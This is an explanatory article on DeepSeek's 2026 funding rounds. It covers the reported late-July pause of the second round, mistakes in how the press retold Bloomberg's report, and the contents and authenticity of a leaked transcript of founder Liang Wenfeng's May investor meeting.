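# DeepSeek's July 2026 fundraising pause and its effect on investors and the second round

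## How private funding rounds work, and DeepSeek's first one

On 25 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, had told some prospective investors that it would not sign agreements they had expected to sign within days. The report, carried by Fortune (2026), attributed this partly to founder Liang Wenfeng's frustration that his private remarks to investors had spread online. *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, an article in the business magazine Caijing (财经), reported that talks had resumed by 5 August and that DeepSeek planned to raise 50 billion yuan and finish signing in late August.

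The paused round was DeepSeek's second sale of shares to outsiders. The first had closed only weeks before the pause, and its terms largely explain why Liang was able to pause the second.

Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund (a fund that trades on mathematical models). The Information described High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model matched leading American systems at a low price and technology shares fell. Even then it took no outside capital, which it hardly needed. *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (慢放, 2026) put High-Flyer's 2025 return at 56.55% and the assets it managed at more than 70 billion yuan.

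Reuters reported that DeepSeek changed course in 2026 because it wanted more computing capacity and better benefits for its staff. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, says larger companies had been courting DeepSeek's core researchers since the second half of 2025 with packages of tens of millions of yuan, in some cases over 100 million, while DeepSeek had no mature share-option scheme to retain them. Options are hard to value when no outsider has ever put a price on the shares, and a funding round sets one. The same commentary put the cost of a single training run at over $500 million, now that DeepSeek was moving its models from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. That is about two-thirds of High-Flyer's annual profit, which the commentary gave, on hearsay, as about 5 billion yuan. The Information reported a more specific trigger, alarm inside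 DeepSeek at Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. These accounts are broadly consistent, though none comes from DeepSeek itself.

### From talks to closing

In a private funding round, a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange sells shares to investors it chooses. Investors first see some of the company's figures, question the founder and negotiate the price. The company then decides how much each investor can put in, which is called the allocation. This is a formality when investors are scarce, but in a crowded round an investor who offers 3 billion yuan may be allowed to invest only 1 billion, or nothing.

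Signing comes next and binds the investor and the company to the deal. Until then, either side can usually walk away, even with the main terms written into a term sheet, because most of a term sheet is not binding. Money and shares change hands at closing, sometimes weeks after signing. A Chinese company also enters its new shareholders in a public register, and outsiders' firm information about DeepSeek's first round came from there.

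Reports of the same deal can look contradictory because these steps happen at different times. The Financial Times, as relayed by 金融界's *DeepSeek估值曝光* (2026), reported that DeepSeek completed the first round at the end of May, while The Information reported that it closed in mid-June. Filings by one small investor, the listed luggage maker Anhui Korrun (开润股份), give more detail. 开润股份's *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026), a stock exchange filing, disclosed that on 29 May its subsidiary signed the partnership agreement of a fund run by the venture firm Monolith. The fund's investors had paid in full by 17 June, Reuters reported from a later filing, and the investment in DeepSeek was complete on 15 July, nearly seven weeks after the subsidiary signed. The date on which the fund signed with DeepSeek is not public. The earlier press dates probably refer to agreement or payment, and the July date to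 the last formalities.

The price of a round can be stated as a pre-money or a post-money valuation. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. An investor's share is the sum invested divided by the post-money valuation. If a bakery chain and an investor agree that the business is worth 90 million yuan, and the investor puts in 10 million, the post-money valuation is 100 million and the investor owns 10%. Anyone who knows that 10 million bought 10% can work out the post-money valuation, which is how journalists calculated DeepSeek's.

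### Who put in what

金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) has the fullest list of investors, with amounts that add up to about 51 billion yuan. Most other reports round this to 50 billion, or $7.4 billion. The last column below shows the stake each amount would buy at a post-money valuation of 351 billion yuan. These stakes are calculated, not reported.

| Investor | Reported sum (billion yuan) | Implied stake |
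|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | see below |
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 10 | 2.85% |
| CATL (batteries) and its affiliate Puquan Capital | 5 | 1.42% |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | 0.85% |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 | 0.85% |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 | 0.85% |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | 0.85% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 0.43% |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 0.43% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | 0.28% |

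The individual sums come from press reports. National Business Daily reporter 叶 (2026) asked Tencent, JD.com, NetEase, CATL and IDG to confirm them for *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, but none replied. Alibaba and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip investor known as the Big Fund, appeared in earlier reports but are missing from these. The Information reported in April that Alibaba was in talks, but Alibaba soon denied any plan to invest. Many had expected the Big Fund to lead the round. Liang led it instead, with his own money, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

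Most of the outside investors hold stakes in a partnership that owns DeepSeek shares. The Information first reported this in June, and 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* gives its account in detail. Liang manages the partnership, and its investors have no vote in DeepSeek. They also accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell. In return, they receive privileged financial information and priority in any later round. The one exception is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, received voting rights and is not subject to the lock-up.

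Investors in DeepSeek's first round cannot sell their shares for five years. Start-ups do not normally forbid sales for so long, and investors trade stakes in private companies such as OpenAI and ByteDance quite actively. According to the people who spoke to The Information, Liang meant the lock-up to filter out investors seeking a quick profit. The terms also affect indirect investors not named in the table. Korrun warned its shareholders, in 开润股份's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), that it might wait longer than planned to get its money out and have fewer ways of doing so.

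Liang's team also asked to check the identity of every limited partner in the investing funds, meaning anyone who had put money into a fund without running it, so that no stake could end up with a stranger. These checks could not keep the partners' names private. In July, Korrun and the vitamin maker By-Health, both listed companies, disclosed their interests in Monolith's fund. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) then reported that the fund's partners included state investors from Zhejiang, Beijing and Suzhou, along with a fund whose manager belongs to a Shanghai newspaper group.

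Reuters said on 16 June, in *China's DeepSeek closes over $7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, that it could not immediately verify The Information's report. The company register has since confirmed the report's outline. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, formed in May, now holds 8.52% of DeepSeek, and the state AI fund holds 0.28% in its own name. The voting terms and the lock-up are in private contracts, so the only evidence for them is still the account of the unnamed sources.

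Liang had secured his position before any of these investors arrived. 慢放 reported that on 27 April DeepSeek raised its registered capital (the subscribed sum used to measure ownership in a Chinese company of this kind) from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang took up the whole increase, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Including his holdings through High-Flyer companies, he then controlled about 84% of DeepSeek and nearly all of the votes. The first round diluted this only slightly. His direct stake is now 31.01%, and the stake of the other old shareholder, the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en, fell from 66% to 60.19%. If Liang directs the votes of both partnerships, as these reports imply, the only votes outside his control are the state fund's 0.28%.

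### 350 billion yuan or 400 billion

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's post-money valuation, its value after the first round's investment. In June, before any document was public, Reuters gave a range of 350 to 400 billion yuan. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) repeated that range in dollars, as $52 billion to $59 billion. One source told Jiang the figure was about 400 billion yuan. The business database Tianyancha also listed nearly 400 billion, which Chinese outlets were still repeating in September. But the Financial Times reported $52 billion, or about 352 billion yuan.

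Korrun's July filing supports the lower figure. Monolith's fund put 2.9 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengli for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. That implies a post-money valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, as 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026) calculated. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gave a similar figure. Jiuan Medical, another listed company, reported paying 750 million yuan through a different fund for roughly 0.21%, which implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan.

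Some Chinese reports extended the valuation range down to 320 or 325 billion yuan because By-Health disclosed that its 130 million yuan had bought 0.04% of DeepSeek. The lower figures look like the result of rounding. By-Health contributed about 4.5% of Monolith's fund, and 4.5% of the fund's stake is 0.037% of DeepSeek, which brings the valuation back to 351 billion yuan.

Reuters called its figure a valuation implied by the transaction because the filings did not specify whether the investors had bought new shares, existing ones or securities with different rights. The register shows that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million to 16.4475 million yuan, and the percentages that 叶 reported in July show that Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en each hold the same amount of it as before. Neither sold anything, so the outsiders must have bought new shares. However, a stake with no vote and a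 five-year lock-up ought to be worth less than one without those limits, and the 351 billion valuation assumes every share is worth the same.

The register also doesn't show where Liang's 20 billion yuan went. Monolith's fund owns 9.70% of Hangzhou Chengli for its 2.9 billion, so the partnership as a whole must have taken in about 30 billion. The eight outside investors in it reportedly paid that much, which leaves no room for a contribution from Liang. His direct holding didn't grow either. The new shares amount to 8.8% of the company, and the outsiders' 31 billion yuan accounts for all of them at a valuation of about 352 billion. If the full 51 billion had bought that 8.8%, DeepSeek would have been worth about 580 billion, a figure nobody has reported. Liang may have used the money to pay for the shares he took in April, or invested it without receiving new shares, or his investment may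 not have been recorded in the register by July.

The most likely explanation for the 400 billion figure may be that someone mistook 350 billion for the pre-money valuation and added the 50 billion raised, though this is a guess. Filings from listed companies support the lower figure, while the higher one is based on a single unnamed source and a database entry. The difference has a modest effect on an investor's stake. Tencent's 10 billion yuan would buy 2.9% of DeepSeek at the lower valuation and 2.5% at the higher.

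### The investors left outside

DeepSeek's valuation rose quickly. In April, it was reportedly looking to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Within a week The Information was reporting a valuation of more than $20 billion, and by June it had passed $50 billion. Demand remained strong despite the higher price. One investor who took part told 财经 that investors had expressed interest in putting more than 100 billion yuan into the first round, of which DeepSeek accepted 50 billion. Some of the institutions that missed out were on the list for the second round.

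This estimate comes from one person, who benefits if DeepSeek looks sought-after. Expressing interest is also easy, and investors tend to ask for more when they expect to receive only part of their request. But the estimate may understate how many outside investors missed out. If Liang's 20 billion is part of the 50 billion accepted, outsiders got only about 31 billion. Other accounts of investors' mood are consistent with the estimate. A venture investor told 叶 that wanting to invest in DeepSeek did not mean Liang would take your money.

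Founders are rarely free to stop a funding round midway, because many are running short of cash and their earlier backers often sit on the board and may oppose a delay. Liang had just raised about 50 billion yuan. Sales could not have sustained DeepSeek, since The Information put its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan, but the new capital meant the company could wait a few weeks for more. The new shareholders could not overrule him either. They had priority in later rounds, which let them join a second round if he held one but did not let them force him to hold it.

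Prospective backers were in an even weaker position. They had no contract to enforce until they signed, and anyone who withdrew could expect another investor to take their place. The lock-up also prevented them from buying shares from existing investors, which is the usual alternative.

DeepSeek still needed the second round, so Liang could not wait indefinitely, but he did not have to complete it by any particular week in July. By the middle of that month, a month after the first round, Reuters was reporting plans to raise up to 50 billion yuan more, and DeepSeek was hiring people to build and run data centres in Inner Mongolia.

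## What Bloomberg reported on 25 July 2026, and what was suspended

By mid-July, DeepSeek was in talks over its second round, and several newsrooms learned of the plan at nearly the same time. The Information, citing three people, reported on 14 July, California time, that DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan. On 15 July, two people told Reuters that the valuation would be about 500 billion yuan, and a third said DeepSeek wanted to raise as much as 50 billion. *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) gives a pre-money valuation of around $70 billion. Bloomberg reported a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan and a raise of at least 10 billion.

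Bloomberg reported a minimum of 10 billion yuan, which could grow with the number of investors who signed, and Reuters reported a maximum of 50 billion, so a round of any size in that range fits both reports. The valuations are also close. At the exchange rate Reuters used, $70 billion was about 474 billion yuan, roughly 5% below Reuters' highest figure of 500 billion. Reuters didn't specify whether that figure included the new money. If it did, the figure would match Bloomberg's 480 billion plus a raise of 20 billion.

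The size of the round mattered to prospective backers mostly because it affected who could invest. At a pre-money valuation of 480 billion yuan, an investment of 1 billion yuan would buy 0.20% of DeepSeek in a 10 billion yuan round and 0.19% in a 50 billion yuan round, but the larger round would have room for five times as many investments of that size.

The size of the increase in DeepSeek's valuation depends on which figure is used for the first round. Reuters' sources put the first round's post-money valuation at about 450 billion yuan. The new valuation would be about 7% higher than that if Bloomberg's figure of 480 billion was right, and about 11% higher if the pre-money valuation was 500 billion. Caixin took a first-round figure of about 350 billion from Korrun's filing, which would make the increases about 37% and 43%.

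Investors had some reasons to consider investing at a valuation of 480 billion yuan. Many had missed out on the first round, and DeepSeek was considering a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's technology board. One of Reuters' sources said it aimed to file by the end of the year. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $400 million to $500 million. Revenue was growing fast, but the valuation was still at least 140 times as large. DeepSeek's costs were growing too. It planned to double its staff, and Reuters had reported that it was hiring engineers to design its own chip for running AI models.

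Reuters' sources said these plans were at an early stage and the terms and timetable might change. One of Jiang and Chen's sources also called the talks preliminary. Ten days later, some investors expected to sign within days.

### The report, claim by claim

Bloomberg published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) on Saturday 25 July. The report relied on "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. Its main claim was that DeepSeek had verbally told some would-be backers that the agreements they expected to sign within days would have to wait.

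DeepSeek gave the notice verbally, so there may be no letter or email to confirm it, only people's memories of the conversation. Fan and Li didn't say who spoke for DeepSeek or on which day. They linked the decision partly to online reports about Liang's remarks, which Chinese media had covered that week, so the notice probably went out between Monday 20 July and Saturday 25 July.

It's also unclear how many investors DeepSeek told about the suspension. The article opens with the claim that DeepSeek had told prospective investors it was suspending the deal, but the next paragraph narrows this to some of them. Fan and Li added that it was unclear whether DeepSeek had informed everyone in the round. They didn't report how many investors had been told, who they were or how much they had hoped to invest. On the day of the report, other prospective investors may still have been expecting to sign.

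The timing suggests the deal was close. Investors who expect to sign within days have usually agreed on the price and know roughly what their allocation will be, so the people DeepSeek told were probably among the furthest along. Fan and Li did not report this; it is an inference from how rounds normally work.

The sources said DeepSeek might choose to resume later but gave no date or conditions. Fan and Li also wrote that negotiations remained "fluid" and that the company might still go ahead. "Fluid" leaves open whether anyone was still negotiating that weekend.

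Fan and Li did not say how many sources they had or which side those sources were on. An investor who got the call would know first-hand that the signing was off, but would know about Liang's frustration only if Liang or someone close to him had mentioned it. The report is therefore stronger evidence that DeepSeek postponed the signing than of why it did so.

DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's emailed questions. Readers can infer little from this, because Fortune published its copy of the article at 23:32 on a Saturday in China. Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the report or reach DeepSeek outside business hours. Its story spread Bloomberg's claims widely but didn't add a second source.

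The closest thing to a denial came on Sunday from an unnamed person at DeepSeek, who told the Chinese outlet Sina Tech that most of the information coming from outside was untrue or mere speculation. 한 (2026) relayed Sina Tech's report in the Korean article *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?* and understood the remark as a response to the reports of a pause, but cautioned that it could not establish what had happened on its own. The person said only "most" and didn't identify which information was wrong, so the pause could still be real. The remark is therefore weak evidence against the pause, and later reporting contradicts it if it was meant to cover the pause.

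### What DeepSeek paused

DeepSeek suspended signing for an unstated time, but nobody reported that it had changed the terms. The first round had already closed and was unaffected. Fan and Li described preparations for the stock market listing as under way.

Fan and Li's sources said DeepSeek had suspended the round "for now" and might resume it. But a founder who wanted to abandon a deal quietly might use the same words, so on 25 July outsiders could not be certain whether this was a pause or a cancellation. The round resumed in early August, confirming that it had been a pause.

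Fan and Li did not report that DeepSeek held up the signing to negotiate a different valuation, though that is possible. They wrote that DeepSeek "had been targeting" 480 billion yuan, but the past tense is a natural way to describe a deal on hold. The terms on which the round resumed are better evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with a price cut. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Funding Round to Raise $8 Billion* relays a Bloomberg report of 6 August that put the valuation at about $74 billion. 财经 reported a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan, which is the same amount, and Reuters had reported about 500 billion before the pause. DeepSeek may have raised its price slightly, from 480 billion to 500 billion, but Bloomberg's 480 billion was a minimum, so the figures are also consistent with no change.

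Fan and Li attributed the pause to a decision by DeepSeek, not to an investor's withdrawal, and they named no backer who had dropped out. A backer may have left quietly around the same time, but that would not explain why DeepSeek was telling others to wait.

The investors Bloomberg described were still waiting to sign, so they had no closing date that either side could have missed. Had they signed, a party that failed to deliver its money or shares on that date would usually have been in breach of contract.

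### Errors in the retellings

Many readers learned of the report second-hand, and several retellings changed it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round after founder’s leaked investor comments* has three errors. One is that it dates the Bloomberg report to Friday, although Reuters placed it on Saturday. A Chinese summary, PANews's *DeepSeek据称告知投资者暂停第二轮融资* (2026), is time-stamped 23:22 Beijing time on 25 July, which also fits Saturday.

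The Next Web also wrote that Liang himself verbally told backers to hold off. Fan and Li attributed the notice to DeepSeek without naming the person who gave it, and no source in the original report said it was Liang. If he had given the notice himself, the investors would have heard his reasons directly, and Bloomberg's account of his frustration would be more credible. The third error was to treat the leaked account of his remarks as genuine, although Bloomberg had said it had not verified the account.

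China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) gives Liang's displeasure as the reason for the suspension, omitting Bloomberg's qualification "in part", and calls the negotiations "ongoing" instead of "fluid". PANews similarly wrote, in Chinese, that negotiations were still in progress. A reader of either would think that talks had continued and only the signing was delayed, which may be true, but Bloomberg did not report it.

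Hsiao (2026) added scrutiny to the story in the headline *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny*. The word "amid" suggests that scrutiny caused the pause without quite asserting it. Bloomberg's sources did not cite market or geopolitical scrutiny as a reason, although Liang's alleged remarks about American chips were certainly sensitive.

ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026) misstates the valuation. It says the pause interrupted a surge that had valued DeepSeek at no less than 480 billion yuan, but that was DeepSeek's asking price in a round that no investor was yet known to have signed. The last price investors had paid valued the company at about 351 billion yuan. The mistake makes the pause look more damaging than it was, because it implies that DeepSeek risked losing a valuation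 it already had.

PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Reportedly Suspends Funding Round Ahead of IPO* (2026) is an accurate summary of the same length. It gives the right day, describes the notice as going to some investors, and presents Liang's frustration as part of the cause.

Another error appeared after the round resumed. Zhang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*, wrote that DeepSeek had restarted the round about a month after suspending it. But the article is dated 5 August, only 11 days after Bloomberg reported the pause, and in it Zhang dates the suspension to the second half of July. The round had not yet been reported a month before 5 August.

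### Caijing's investors

Public records cannot confirm the pause. A company register records completed changes in ownership, so a signing that DeepSeek postponed would not appear there. Korrun and the other listed companies that disclosed their first-round stakes did so because they had invested. The best further evidence is what investors told Caijing (财经).

Several investors told 财经 that the second round had begun by mid-July and then stopped suddenly at the end of the month. Some investors on a list of candidates had learned at the time that the plan to sign was on hold. 财经 attributed this to the investors and cited earlier media reports separately, so it was not just repeating Bloomberg. It asked DeepSeek to confirm the information but had received no reply when it published.

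It's harder to tell whether these investors were independent of Bloomberg's sources, because both groups are anonymous and could overlap. Investors in a deal this prominent would also have read Bloomberg's report by August, and some may have been repeating it.

Some details suggest that 财经 reported independently of Bloomberg. An investor close to DeepSeek spoke to it in late July, though the remark it published from that conversation was about training a new model. Its August article also included information that Bloomberg's lacked. It reported that the list for the second round included those who had missed out on the first, as well as venture firms and companies that had already invested and were considering adding more. Some institutions that had been pursuing a stake said they had heard nothing about a restart and that the process was still on hold for them, which they would have known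 first-hand.

The two accounts differ on who received the notice. Bloomberg described investors who had expected to sign within days, while 财经 described investors on a 候补名单, which usually means a waiting list or a list of reserves. Investors on a waiting list would not normally be about to sign. 财经 may have used the term loosely, as it also applied it to institutions that had missed the first round and were now candidates for the second. Or DeepSeek may have notified both groups, in which case the pause affected more investors than the "some" Bloomberg could confirm.

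Together, the two reports make it very likely that DeepSeek suspended signing in late July. 财经 does not independently support the reported reason, Liang's frustration, because it took this from earlier media coverage and did not attribute it to the investors it had interviewed.

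## What Liang was reported to have told investors

The remarks that reportedly frustrated Liang date from May, when DeepSeek was still arranging its first round. They became public two months later in a machine-generated transcript, which neither DeepSeek nor Liang appears to have publicly confirmed or denied.

### A closed meeting in May

An account of the meeting appeared well before the transcript. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026), published on 18 June by the Chinese outlet *elsewhere*, reported that DeepSeek held the meeting online in mid-May and gave each institution two places. By then the company had chosen most of its investors, but few of them had ever met Liang. He spoke first and then took questions.

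姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, examined a 42-page PDF transcript. According to its notes, the source was an audio file called "deepseek 0520", recorded on 20 May and lasting 3 hours 44 minutes. Someone compiled the PDF on 16 July, using speech recognition and then tidying the text with an AI tool. The notes include a warning that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 searched for the recording but could not find it.

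The PDF did not distinguish between speakers. A fuller Chinese text, hosted by the investment site Gelonghui, labels each passage as Liang, the host or an investor, so an editor probably added the labels later. That version also hides the name of a rival whose open-source releases Liang described as reluctant. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) names the rival as Zhipu. Without the audio, outsiders can't resolve doubts about Liang's exact words, and one of the most sensitive remarks depends on a single word.

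### How the transcript spread

Late on Wednesday 22 July, the outlet elsewhere published 52 remarks from the meeting, gathered from several sources, and cautioned that the wording might differ slightly from the original. It wrote that quotations had already been circulating for a month. The full transcript spread through the industry the same night, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), so it is hard to tell which came first.

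Chinese media covered the investor meeting widely the next day. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) carried a morning report by the technology site IT Home, which TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) summarised in English. The business outlet Yicai based its report on minutes it had seen, and Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relayed that report to readers abroad.

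Longer English versions followed. Despite its title, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* is a selection of 13 questions and answers. The newsletter Sinocism (2026) used Claude, an AI model, to translate a different Chinese edition. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* reproduced the introduction to another English account, which also dated the talk to 20 May.

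Some of this coverage made the remarks look newer than they were. Reuters described the meeting as recent, and *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) placed it during the second round. The transcript supports a date in May. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek's last release was probably in late April, which is consistent with the release of its V4 models that month, and that the next would probably come in late June.

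### Who vouched for it

The strongest endorsement of the transcript came from 李 and 温, who obtained it on 23 July. They wrote that institutional investors in DeepSeek had verified that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Those investors were in a position to know, but 李 and 温 did not name them. It is also unlikely that anyone checked all 34,000 characters from memory.

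Other journalists were more cautious. Zhang wrote in Yicai's English report, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li had not verified them, but their sources attributed Liang's frustration to reports about his comments to investors during the first round, which implies that he had made comments of that kind.

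Sina Tech asked an unnamed DeepSeek employee about market rumours that the leak had disrupted the second round and the listing. The employee dismissed outside reports but did not deny that the transcript was genuine.

An anecdote that appears in both Liu's account and the Gelonghui text makes a forgery less likely. Liu wrote in June that a corporate investor had spent ten minutes introducing himself and asking three long questions, and that Liang forgot the third and had to ask him to repeat it. In the Gelonghui text, an investor talks at length about his company's culture before asking about DeepSeek's partners and its hardware. He then adds a question about training data, and by the time he returns to hardware, Liang has forgotten what he asked. A forger could have borrowed the story from Liu, but would probably have copied it more neatly. The two accounts also differ on a small detail,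 as Liu wrote that the meeting used Tencent's video system, while the host in the transcript mentions a Zoom chat window.

姚 found the transcript's style close to that of Liang's two long published interviews, from 2023 and 2024, but this is weaker evidence that the transcript is real, because a forger could have read them too. It is probably a real record of the meeting with some words wrong.

### Nvidia chips, including "noncompliant" ones

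In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous month or two. Large batches of further machines were due over the next few months, nearly all of them Nvidia's.

Liang wanted to spend all of the investors' money on chips and would pay a premium for them, because a chip earned back its cost in about ten months while a bank deposit paid about 2% a year. He would have been delighted to spend everything within six months, but didn't think he could find enough chips at a reasonable price. He said that spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would already be an excellent result. If he was right, much of the first round's money would still be unspent at the end of the year.

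Late in the meeting, Liang said that big Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" cards (不合规的卡). He didn't specify which rules these cards would break or say that DeepSeek had already bought any. The likely rules are American export controls, which restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but that is an inference.

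The context suggests that Liang did say "noncompliant", although in Chinese it differs from "compliant" by one syllable, which speech recognition software could easily have added by mistake. He was explaining why DeepSeek depended less on Huawei than its larger rivals did, and compliant chips wouldn't explain the difference because those rivals could buy them too. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, also reports that he said "noncompliant" and treats the remark as revealing.

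The remark was most likely to matter to export-control officials in Washington. Reuters reported on 23 July that the United States had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it considered security risks to a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters did not mention the noncompliant chips, but a founder's apparent admission would help any official who wanted DeepSeek on the list, and could prompt an investigation of its suppliers. DeepSeek might then struggle to buy the chips its backers were funding.

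Zhang, 林 and The Low Down all left the remark out. Only The Low Down hinted at why, writing that parts of the transcript were more sensitive and that it was publishing a selection.

### Huawei's chips

Liang said that Huawei's new 950 systems, which link many chips together, could do every task that Nvidia's GB300 systems could, and that he would consider them a substitute even at twice the price. But it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and Huawei's arrived two years later.

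Liang's main worry was chip supply. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, while large internet companies were getting perhaps well over 100,000. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 Huawei chips, so DeepSeek had been allocated about 8% of that number. He expected shortages to last through 2028 but probably not beyond five years. Huawei's chips would also stay useful for three years at most, compared with five for Nvidia's.

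DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help Huawei build up the software that programmers need to use them. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has long kept customers from switching to other chips. Liang thought this advantage was quickly disappearing, partly because AI could now write the replacement code and partly because of TileLang, a programming language that lets DeepSeek move its work between different companies' chips. He expected to show within a year that the software for Chinese chips was good enough.

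Huawei might still have disliked seeing its allocations and the four-to-one ratio in public, though no source reports that it complained. Liang thought the figure of 16,000 could be made public, but the host asked the investors not to pass on numbers, including chip counts, or share screen recordings.

Zhang's report was more favorable to Huawei than the transcript. It described the 950 system as comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, but left out the four-to-one ratio and the two-year delay. The investors at the meeting seem to have had doubts, since ChinaTalk found that training models on Chinese chips drew more questions than any other topic.

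### The gap with the United States

Liang gave several estimates of how far DeepSeek trailed American companies. In a single answer he suggested 12 months, 12 to 18 months and 6 to 12 months, then rounded the gap to two years and said DeepSeek had achieved this with a twentieth of the computing power. Zhang reported a gap of 12 to 18 months. Liang aimed to cut it to six months and then three.

He blamed the gap on computing power, not talent. He said the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each piece of text they processed, while Chinese models used tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to run a model that large even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan. He said it was unrealistic to overtake the Americans across the board while the difference in computing power remained so great.

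But he also thought that Chinese models could match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, at the kind of work AI was already doing. Fan and Li's summary of the Chinese coverage mentioned a "persistent lag" but left out this more optimistic view.

The Next Web argued in its article on the pause that the remarks were awkward because Beijing was promoting the idea that Chinese AI companies were rapidly catching up, but it cited no official who had objected. Chinese outlets were free to report the gap, at least at first. Yicai, which Reuters describes as state-owned, mentioned it in a headline, and 林's article appeared on the news site of DeepSeek's home city. 林 also quoted the more hopeful side of Liang's argument, including his aim of narrowing the gap.

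Liang could also have annoyed Beijing by telling the investors that DeepSeek had to be able to support itself because the government would not give it "a single cent" (The Low Down's translation). A state AI fund then invested in the first round. ChinaTalk suggested that Liang was reassuring investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully. This fits the context, since he was answering a question about how far DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's former research laboratory.

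### Research before revenue

Most of the meeting was about how DeepSeek meant to run its business, a less contentious subject. Liang said the company's only real goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He described its chatbot and the access it sells to businesses as by-products, and said DeepSeek was still a long way from making commerce its priority.

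DeepSeek therefore sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. Liang called this a sixfold profit, which matches a server life of five years, or 60 months, excluding electricity and other running costs. He said customers would use the service almost as much at twice the price, so doubling it would nearly double revenue, but he chose not to.

This would matter to anyone buying DeepSeek's shares after a listing, because they would be investing in a company whose founder says he leaves money uncollected, though that is also an inference. One investor asked how Liang would balance research against the demands of public shareholders. Liang answered that he wanted both, and that if technical progress stopped, selling access to DeepSeek's models could support a listed company on its own.

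Liang reportedly said that business revenue could reach several hundred million dollars in 2026, and that it would cover all of DeepSeek's costs at about $1 billion. The Information estimated in July that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was at most half that amount.

Liang also expected DeepSeek to keep its models open-source, probably including the strongest ones, so that anyone could download and run them. He argued that this did DeepSeek no harm because other companies couldn't run the models as cheaply. But he acknowledged that if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, a competitor could undercut it even if it ran the same model less efficiently. Open-source models therefore limit DeepSeek's margins, which a buyer paying 480 billion yuan for the company would need to take into account.

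### What Bloomberg had already reported

Very little of this business strategy was new in July. On 22 May, two days after the date on the recording, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek's managers had told potential investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialisation. It also reported that Liang had promised, in at least one investor meeting, to keep developing open-source models while pursuing AGI. That may well have been the recorded meeting, but Bloomberg did not name its sources, and the closeness of the dates does not prove it.

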